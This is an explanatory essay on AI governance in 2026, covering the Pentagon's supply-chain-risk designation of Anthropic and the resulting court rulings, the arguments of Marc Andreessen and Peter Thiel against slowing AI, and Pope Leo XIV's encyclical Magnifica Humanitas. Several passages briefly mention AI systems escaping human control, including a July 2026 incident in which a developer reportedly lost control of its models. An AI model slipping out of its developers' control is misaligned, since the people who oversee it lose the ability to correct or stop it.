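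American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic won a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August.

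In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

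On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats make more sense as two ways of forcing the same concession than as judgements about risk, because they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

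Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even non-military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

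### Whether a supplier can limit the military

The government argued that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the military fights, and that a company should not be able to overrule them through its terms of service. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation can hardly wait for a company's approval. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made a milder argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

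This is a good argument for buying from another company, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with. It is weaker support for the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms. If the Pentagon broke them, Anthropic's remedy was a contract claim.

The argument applies to contractors to some degree, because Anthropic's terms restrict the Pentagon indirectly if a company builds Claude into a weapons system. Michael made this point on CNBC on 20 November 2026, when he asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). But he also said that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development in general, which is much broader than the two restrictions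 in the court record. A contractor would also have no reason, under any version of the argument, to stop using Claude to write marketing copy for its civilian customers.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to make the designation, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently.

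| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

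In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, punished it without giving it a chance to respond, and misused the law. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. He had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

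The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against court interference with military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

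Katsas and Rao then upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority decided that this counts as manipulating the product, whatever the motive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges read the law as concerned with what a supplier does to a product's function. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

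Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could designate any frontier developer, not just Anthropic, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would then have to choose which company to punish on some other basis, such as how much it trusts each one, and it would probably have less trust in a company that criticises it in public.

People who rarely agree supported Anthropic in the case. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief for the company, as did the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wants to override state AI laws. Catholic theologians and ethicists filed one on 16 March, and the appeals court accepted it in April. In October, Catholic theologians and former national security officials asked the full court to rehear the case. One argument in their filings was that Anthropic's position fits Catholic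 teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The theologians' support showed that the objection to autonomous weapons did not come only from a company, but there is no sign that it changed a judge's vote.

### Retaliation or a contract dispute

In an ordinary contract dispute, the Pentagon would have cancelled its agreement and used another model. To prove retaliation, or government punishment for speech, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had not spoken.

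The government's best evidence was that Anthropic had warned about AI for years without being punished, and that the measures came only after it refused the contract terms. In their April order, the appeals judges called the refusal the impetus for the designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private.

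The Pentagon's own documents make this hard to believe. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The two restrictions had been in place the whole time the Pentagon was clearing and praising the company, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said "I think we are very close here", which would be unusual if he thought the company would sabotage the Pentagon.

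MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes 17 former officials who thought the timing revealed the motive, since Hegseth announced his decision four days before he formally made it. Several had served under Democratic presidents, so they were not neutral, but the dates are undisputed.

The record therefore strongly supports Lin's finding that the punishment went beyond a contract dispute and that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for it. Her finding does not settle the question, because the appeals court rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim against the other designation. But the majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions in the separate case.

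There is less evidence that the government punished Anthropic for AI safety advocacy in general. In a memo to staff, Amodei said the Pentagon disliked the company partly because it supported AI regulation. Hegseth also derided the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety. But the official documents repeatedly cited Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, not its support for laws such as SB 53.

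Other companies may not care much about the difference. Before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it, and one partner had switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Any supplier considering raising them now knows it might face similar consequences.

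### The position in November 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump asked the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November, the government also opposed a rehearing (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favored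 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures, including Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and other federal agencies may use Claude. The remaining restrictions are fairly close to what the government's argument about suppliers could justify, but they still include a label designed for saboteurs.

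Anthropic has kept its two restrictions despite the pressure. The company claims that the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business, though no court has confirmed this figure. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing. The government has also kept working with Anthropic where it needs to. Senior White House officials discussed the company's Mythos model with Amodei in April, while the Pentagon was telling the courts that it could not trust him.

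## Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and the moral case against slowing AI

Companies and their allies usually object to the cost or wording of AI rules, or to who writes them. The technology investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel also argue that slowing AI is morally wrong. Andreessen argues that delay kills people whom AI could have saved. Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks that fear of AI and other dangers could lead people to accept a world dictatorship, which he connects with the Antichrist of Christian prophecy.

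### A duty to build

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He expected it to improve everything from medicine to the arts, and thought that anyone who feared that AI might decide to kill humanity misunderstood what software is.

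In October 2023, Marc Andreessen presented developing AI as a moral duty in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It opens with a list of what he calls lies, including that technology takes our jobs, threatens our health and is always about to ruin everything. Further on, he writes that slowing AI will cost lives, and that preventing the AI that would have saved people is a form of murder.

Delaying a good medicine can kill people, but whether that makes AI rules wrong depends on how many deaths the rules would prevent. Suppose a safety law delays by six months an AI-designed drug that would save 100,000 people a year, so that 50,000 people die. If the law also reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of one in 160,000 would save as many lives, on average, as the delay costs. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the answer depends almost entirely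 on how likely a person already thought the catastrophe was. Andreessen puts that likelihood near zero, so he and the safety advocates disagree mostly about facts. The six-month delay is also an assumption, since a law like SB 53, which makes developers publish plans and report incidents, need not delay a drug at all.

Andreessen also complained that people who warned of extinction offered no testable hypothesis and could not say what would prove them wrong. The complaint was fair in 2023. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a partial answer, because it showed that a leading developer can lose control of its models for a time, though not that such a loss could end in extinction.

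Andreessen also described part of the AI risk movement as a cult, in the tradition of sects that predicted the end of the world, and said that it was already calling for violence. He probably meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about extinction. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on large training runs. He was proposing that states enforce a treaty, not that private citizens attack anyone. The cult description is also a poor fit for the heads of three leading AI companies, who had just signed the extinction statement.

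In November 2025 Andreessen posted a mocking meme in reply to Pope Leo XIV, who had written on X that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment. Andreessen deleted the meme after many people criticised him. The pope had not called for a law or a pause in his post, so an opponent of regulation had little to object to.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's 2023 essay also applied Bruce Yandle's model of Baptists and bootleggers to AI. In the model, sincere Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to support a rule, while bootleggers profit from it and may quietly help it along. The two groups don't need to like each other or talk. Andreessen used the example of Prohibition, the US ban on making and selling alcohol from 1920 to 1933, rather than Sunday sales laws. Bootleggers grew rich selling alcohol illegally because the ban had closed their legal competitors.

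SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Andreessen called people who spread a "moral panic" about AI the Baptists and those who exploit it the bootleggers. By bootleggers he meant chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few large developers and kept out start-ups and open-source projects. He warned that in such coalitions the bootleggers tend to get what they want.

Prohibition is a weak example of how rules come about. Bootleggers made their fortunes after the ban, so their profits are evidence of who gained from it, not of who got it passed. The model explains an AI rule only if a company gains from the rule, asked for it, and got it in a form that serves the company better than it serves safety.

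Three weeks before Andreessen published his essay, Sam Altman had asked Congress for an AI licensing agency. This made Altman a good candidate for what Andreessen called a "bootlegger", someone who supports regulation because it would protect their business from competitors. But Congress never created the agency, and the later California bills fit Andreessen's argument poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, and SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, gives Anthropic little advantage over them.

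The bootleggers-and-Baptists model fits opponents of AI rules at least as well. People who sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases can be the Baptists, and investors whose start-ups would pay for compliance can be the bootleggers. Andreessen is both, since he makes the moral argument and helps fund Leading the Future, the political network for lighter rules, though that doesn't make him wrong about medicine.

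### Thiel's lectures in San Francisco and Rome

Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in September and October 2025. Tickets cost $200 and phones were banned, according to Michaelson's *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*. The organiser, a Christian nonprofit called ACTS 17 Collective, told the audience to keep the contents off the record. Clarke (2025) reports in *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* that Thiel called the secrecy "a pretty good marketing shtick" in one of the lectures. Recordings and transcripts soon reached several newspapers.

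Thiel repeated the series near the Vatican on 16–18 March 2026 (Faggioli, 2026, *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*). The National Catholic Reporter noted that the Catholic universities first associated with the event later denied any official involvement.

Apart from the leaks, Thiel has set out the argument publicly in a long interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, and in two essays he wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative religious magazine. The first essay, *Voyages to the End of the World*, appeared in November 2025.

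Thiel's argument begins with real dangers. Nuclear weapons made it possible to destroy civilisation, and people have since added climate change, engineered diseases and AI to the list. Unlike Andreessen, Thiel does not deny these dangers. Frightened people then want safety, which no single government seems able to provide because a bomb or a virus can come from any country. A 1946 American film about atomic weapons presented the choice in its title, *One World or None*. According to The Singju Post's transcript of the interview, Robinson quoted a newer version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that such problems need "effective global governance".

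Thiel thinks fear of the end of the world could let a tyrant take it over. Older novels about the Antichrist never really explain why everyone would hand power to one man, and he thinks this fear supplies the reason. The essay illustrates this with the comic book *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of people, and the United States and the Soviet Union form a world government in response.

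Thiel regards a world government as the greater evil. A dictator who rules one country has foreign rivals, and his subjects can sometimes escape abroad, but nobody could flee a world state or defeat it from outside. He therefore restates "one world or none" as "Antichrist or Armageddon", and he and Wolfe answer "neither". They put their hope in "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities", which offers little guidance for dealing with a dangerous AI model.

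The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private 'Antichrist lectures'* (2025) reports, based on leaked recordings, that Thiel called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of technology or AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, includes Yudkowsky in this group and explains that Thiel sees its members as unwitting helpers, not villains. In the libertarian magazine Reason, *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives a friendlier account, describing the lectures mainly as a warning about government overreach.

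Reporters have sometimes read ideas from the lectures into the essays. The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, July 2026), mostly argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and suspected the liberal theologian Hans Küng, who wanted a shared ethic for all religions, of being an Antichrist figure. It mentions AI only in a list of things that young people fear and does not discuss regulating it, but Lichtenberg presented the essay as a portrait of a technology and climate regulator. Thiel and Wolfe call the theory that Pope Francis was the Antichrist "tempting" but say Benedict suspected somebody else. Faggioli complained that Thiel left open whether Francis was the Antichrist.

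### The biblical passages and the restrainer

The word "antichrist" appears in the Bible only in the letters of John, one of which says that many antichrists have already come. Christians drew the idea of a single world tyrant from several other books. In Daniel 7, four beasts stand for empires, and a "little horn" that grows on the last one overcomes other kings. In 2 Thessalonians 2, Paul expects a "man of sin" to appear before Christ returns. In Revelation 13, a beast from the sea gains power over every nation.

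The verse that matters most to Thiel's politics is 1 Thessalonians 5:3, in which sudden destruction comes while people are saying "peace and safety." Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, quotes Thiel calling the phrase the Antichrist's slogan. But the verse doesn't mention the Antichrist or any government. It is a warning to people who wrongly feel secure, and an AI safety advocate could quote it as fairly as Thiel does.

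Paul also writes in 2 Thessalonians 2 that something is holding the man of sin back for now. He calls it the *katechon*, Greek for "that which restrains", but does not say what it is. The theologian Farrow explains in *Corrupting the Katechon* that Christians long associated it with rulers who punish wrongdoing, and that Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazis in 1933, made the idea popular again. Bullard writes in *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* that Thiel learned about Schmitt's theories some thirty years ago from Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian.

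Farrow reads Thiel's restrainer as the entrepreneur, who keeps technology moving too fast for a world government to capture it. This gives a venture capitalist's ordinary work a religious purpose. Thiel also seems to want America to restrain China, but any power strong enough to hold back a world tyrant could become one itself. Farrow worries that America may become more like China in the process, with the help of companies such as Palantir that collect and analyse data for governments.

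### The theologians' replies

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, answered Thiel on 14 March 2026, two days before the Rome lectures began. His essay in the French journal Le Grand Continent was titled *The American heresy: should Peter Thiel be burned at the stake?* The question echoes Simone de Beauvoir's essay on the Marquis de Sade, and Yuin Labs points out that French readers know this wording as a sign that the writer will take a dangerous thinker seriously.

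Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026) reported that Benanti had called Thiel a heretic. Benanti used the word in a political rather than a religious sense, a distinction Thiel acknowledged in his July essay. He described Thiel's whole career as heresy "against the liberal consensus", meaning that Thiel rejects the foundations on which people with different beliefs live together. Benanti's criticism is therefore mainly about democracy, and someone with no religion could share it.

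Other theologians attacked Thiel's use of scripture. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, in an April interview reproduced by Astrid, said that Thiel reduces the whole history of Christianity to a binary that fits a conclusion he had already reached. Farrow thinks the Bible doesn't offer a choice between "Antichrist or Armageddon", because in it the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and is destroyed in it. Farrow also asks why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Christ.

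Palaver has tried to correct the way Thiel used his lessons. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), he argues that Christians should not look to a political power for protection from the Antichrist. He draws on René Girard, the philosopher who taught Thiel at Stanford and who, by Palaver's account, thought sincere Christian faith was restraint enough.

Thiel and Wolfe themselves list earlier figures suspected of being the Antichrist, including Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt. That record is another reason why anyone who thinks his political opponents are helping the Antichrist should probably doubt it.

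### Treaties without a world state

Safety advocates reply that they are not asking for a world government. Audits and incident reports require only ordinary national laws. Even Yudkowsky's institute, which wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an agreement between states with inspections of large computing clusters, and the states would remain separate.

Thiel's own example counts against the fear that an AI treaty would lead to tyranny. His November essay presents President John F. Kennedy's speech of June 1963, which called for lasting peace and an end to arms, as a revival of the "one world" project. That August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. All three countries remained sovereign, and the United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies. The treaty left out underground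 tests, largely because the governments could not agree on how to check for them. AI training may be even harder to check, which is a reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work but not evidence that it would produce a tyrant.

Thiel also argues against national regulation. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, he said that Pope Leo was in effect working for the Chinese Communists, because the pope's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls for AI regulation, might influence Americans but not Beijing. The National Catholic Reporter, citing CNN, noted that the audience laughed. Thiel's two arguments together rule out almost any regulation, since in his view China would win if America regulated alone and the Antichrist would win if all countries regulated together. Because they reject rules in advance, these arguments give legislators no way to tell a good rule from a bad one.

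### The danger of emergency powers

Thiel's strongest argument is his warning about the powers governments take in an emergency, and it doesn't depend on theology. To stop dangerous AI projects, a government has to know what people are doing with their computers. Bostrom's paper even considers near-total surveillance as a way to stop a single person from causing a catastrophe. Officials could use the same access against journalists or political opponents, and they would have an excuse to keep it for as long as the danger lasted, which for AI could be forever.

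The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that it is realistic to worry that a power one administration uses for AI safety could be used by the next for something else. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models, and Pete Hegseth later threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its last limits on Claude.

This is a reason to write emergency powers carefully. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, for example, it could require a judge to review each suspension of work on a model within days, and make the power to suspend expire unless lawmakers renew it. A duty to publish a safety plan carries much less of this danger, since it gives officials information but no power to stop the work. Doing nothing also carries the risk that worries Thiel, because a government is most likely to seize sweeping powers just after a disaster.

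Thiel's business interests are a reason to question his warning, but they don't show that it is wrong. Palantir sells governments the kind of data analysis that a surveillance state would need, and Lichtenberg notes that the company's business depends on light oversight.

### Effect on policy

Thiel and JD Vance connected after Thiel spoke at Yale Law School in 2011, according to The Catholic Herald (2026). Vance later worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel co-founded, and Thiel gave $15 million to a super PAC that supported Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. In his 2026 memoir, Vance, who became a Catholic, credits Thiel with a major part in his spiritual journey and calls him "possibly the smartest person I'd ever met".

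If Thiel's theology had shaped policy, it should show in what Vance has said. His Paris speech of February 2025 made its case with arguments about incumbents, allies and authoritarian rivals, not prophecy. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026) recalled that in May 2025 he said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI but the Catholic Church was. Vance called Leo's encyclical "very profound" when it was published a year later, and a month after that Thiel accused Leo of helping China.

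In May 2026, Trump backed out of signing an executive order that would have given the government more power over AI systems. POLITICO Magazine attributed the reversal to concerns from David Sacks and others, in an article that Simple News Channel republished as *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?*. Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about the pope and opposes Thiel, told The Contrarian that Thiel had also helped to stop the order, but no other reporting confirms this.

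Sacks's public argument resembles Thiel's. Letters from Leo's *'The Grand Humbling'* reported that Sacks warned that governments given sweeping power over AI in the name of safety would eventually use it for surveillance and control. But libertarians were saying this about the state long before Thiel lectured on the Antichrist, and Sacks did not need Thiel's theology to make the argument. No official has publicly given that theology as a reason for a decision on AI. Until one does, or private papers show that it was a reason, Thiel's donations and friendships better explain whatever influence he has.

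## The Vatican and the encyclical Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), about protecting people as AI spreads, on 25 May 2026. In it he asks for strong laws, independent oversight and a limit on what machines may decide in war. The Vatican cannot impose any of this, so it has to persuade people, and it began trying long before Leo became pope.

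### A decade of talks with the industry

Church officials had been talking to Silicon Valley companies for about ten years by the time of the encyclical, according to Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’* In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it with the academy, endorsing transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other religious leaders followed in Hiroshima in July 2024.

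The Rome Call showed that very different religions could agree about AI, both with each other and with large companies. They could agree partly because the call has no inspectors or penalties, so a company that signs can decide for itself how much transparency is enough. Six years later, in May 2026, the academy's president, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, said the current debate gave the call "very strong confirmation", according to Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026).

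Pope Francis spoke about AI in June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a G7 summit. TVN24's *Papież apeluje o "rozbrojenie" sztucznej inteligencji* quotes Leo's later summary of that speech, in which Francis called AI both fascinating and dangerous and said no machine should ever decide to take a human life.

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on how AI differs from human intelligence. It covered education, health care, work and war, and applied the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, under which the smallest or most local body able to handle a problem should do so. The note also mentioned that some researchers see an existential risk in autonomous weapons, and said this danger deserved serious attention. It ranked well below an encyclical. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary published by ecumenism.net, describes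 the encyclical's greater authority as one of the main changes from the earlier note.

Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things") had defended factory workers. He thought AI was causing another industrial revolution.

The next month, Google, IBM, Anthropic and Palantir sent speakers to a conference in Rome on AI ethics and corporate governance, according to *Pope: Intelligence is seeking life's true meaning*, a report on the website of the American bishops' conference (USCCB). The second day took place in the pope's palace. In his *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) wrote that the choice of venue showed the Church's wish to join discussions that affect "the present and future of our human family".

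These meetings also gave the companies a chance to influence the Vatican. Vatican officials declined to say who had contributed to the encyclical, so outsiders cannot check whether any company did.

### What Leo asks for

Leo signed the text on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. He deals with AI itself mainly in paragraphs 92 to 117, and with weapons in chapter five.

In paragraph 98, Leo describes AI systems as "cultivated" rather than built. Developers train a frontier model on huge amounts of data, and it acquires abilities that nobody programmed and that its makers may not fully understand. With ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the line of code that caused a mistake. People can use this lack of understanding to argue for or against AI rules. Lofgren and Eshoo opposed SB 1047 partly because researchers had not yet developed reliable tests, while Leo wants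 law and oversight even though the systems are poorly understood.

Paragraph 105 of the encyclical is about accountability. In a typical case, software rejects a job applicant, the employer blames the supplier, and the supplier blames the data. At the launch, Leo XIV spoke of algorithms that can deny people health care, work or security because of data "tainted by prejudice and injustice" (*Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The European Union's rules on high-risk uses of AI are meant to prevent this kind of harm, but the EU delayed them two months after the encyclical appeared.

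Leo writes that abstract ethics is not enough, and asks for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who accept their responsibility. He also wants political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities still have time to take part and ask questions. Companies have argued since 2024 that delay helps only China, while Leo treats time as necessary for the public to decide at all.

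Paragraph 107 comes closest to the technical debate. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system behave as people intend. Leo objects that alignment does not settle whose intentions count, and writes that making AI more moral "is not enough" when only a handful of people decide what counts as moral.

Leo is right that these are separate problems. Suppose a company trains a model to follow its rules perfectly, and 500 million people ask it for advice about marriage, politics or a dying parent. Perhaps fifty employees wrote those rules, and every improvement in alignment gives them more power. But if a parliament wrote fairer rules, they would achieve nothing unless the company could make the model follow them. Fair rules therefore depend on the technical work that Leo finds insufficient, and his paragraph gives no reason to do less of it.

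In paragraph 108 Leo treats data as a common good. This follows an old Catholic teaching that the world's resources are meant for everyone and that private ownership has to respect this. The idea applies easily to a model trained on the writing of millions of people who received nothing for it, but what a government should do about it is less clear. Lawmakers could tax the companies, make them pay for licences, or force them to share data with smaller rivals. Sharing would reduce the concentration of power, but in some fields it would increase the danger of misuse. Shared biology data, for example, could be used to train a specialised model that might help someone design a virus.

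### "Disarming" AI

Leo's best-known statement is that AI needs to be "disarmed". In paragraph 110 he explains that this means freeing it from a mentality of "armed" competition. He includes economic as well as military competition, such as the race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets to dominate a market or a rival country.

At the launch he compared this to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. He said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone, so he was not asking anyone to abolish it. The comparison is a good argument for public control of a powerful technology, but it is less useful as a model for a treaty. When governments reduced their nuclear arsenals, inspectors could check by counting warheads. A change of mentality can't be checked that way, so a company could say it has given up racing and still carry on.

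In the same speech, Leo asked for vigilance about technology, quoting Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians: "Let us not sleep as others do, but let us keep awake." The line comes three verses after the "peace and safety" verse that Peter Thiel uses against people who want AI rules.

Leo is much more specific about weapons, writing that it is "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems. He also wants the chain of command behind any strike with AI weapons to be traceable. Winfield and colleagues report that he called the Church's "just war" theory, its conditions for justified force, outdated because of advances in military technology.

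Leo's rule on lethal decisions resembles one of the two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon, but the reasons differ. Amodei objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough, an objection that gets weaker as the models improve. If an autonomous drone one day hit the wrong person once in 200 strikes and a tired soldier did so once in 100, the drone would be the better choice under Amodei's argument. Leo would still object, because he thinks a person must make the decision and answer for it.

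A defender of the drone could reply that, in that case, twice as many innocent people would die under Leo's rule. Accountability partly answers this objection, because commanders who expect to be held responsible have a reason to be careful, and nobody can put a drone on trial. But a court's power to punish the soldier doesn't help the people he kills by mistake. People who care most about the number of deaths will probably not accept Leo's position if the machines become clearly more accurate than soldiers. For now, Leo's rule and Amodei's lead to the same policy.

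### Where the encyclical and AI safety advocacy differ

SB 1047 is a useful comparison because safety advocates sponsored it and its text was unusually detailed.

| Subject | *Magnifica Humanitas* | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent oversight | An independent audit every year |
| Pace | Politicians able to slow development | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
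| Values | A few people should not decide them for everyone | No rule |
| Weapons | No irreversible lethal decisions by AI | Precautions against helping people make weapons of mass destruction |
| Jobs | Profit cannot justify systematically sacrificing them | No rule |
| Most extreme danger | Superintelligence and extinction not taken up | Mass casualties, including from models acting with little human oversight |

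Leo and the safety advocates both dislike the race to develop AI, worry about systems that nobody understands, and believe that companies should not supervise themselves. But he does not discuss superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) or the possibility that it could end humanity. The Vatican knew about this worry, since *Antiqua et Nova* had mentioned existential risk sixteen months earlier.

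One likely reason is that Leo XIV took Leo XIII as his model. Leo XIII wrote about workers who were already suffering in factories, and Leo XIV writes mainly about people whom technology is already harming. Another likely reason is that he limits his own authority. 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект* quotes a passage in which he writes that on many specific questions the Church does not claim to have the final word and welcomes honest debate among experts. Experts disagree widely about extinction, and a pope would find it awkward to have to correct a forecast he had made in an encyclical.

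Leo's view of machines may also have contributed to his focus on the danger from people who own and use them. He has said that AI systems are tools, with no body, no experience and no feeling of joy or pain. But a machine can escape human control without having feelings, as viruses do. A safety advocate can therefore accept everything Leo believes about the soul and still think that he has left out the worst danger, which is losing control of AI.

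Because of this omission, a government that followed the encyclical closely would regulate hiring software and ban autonomous weapons, but it might pay little attention to a developer whose own safety tests went wrong. Still, Leo may have reached a wider audience by writing about familiar subjects, as opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws did by raising similar worries.

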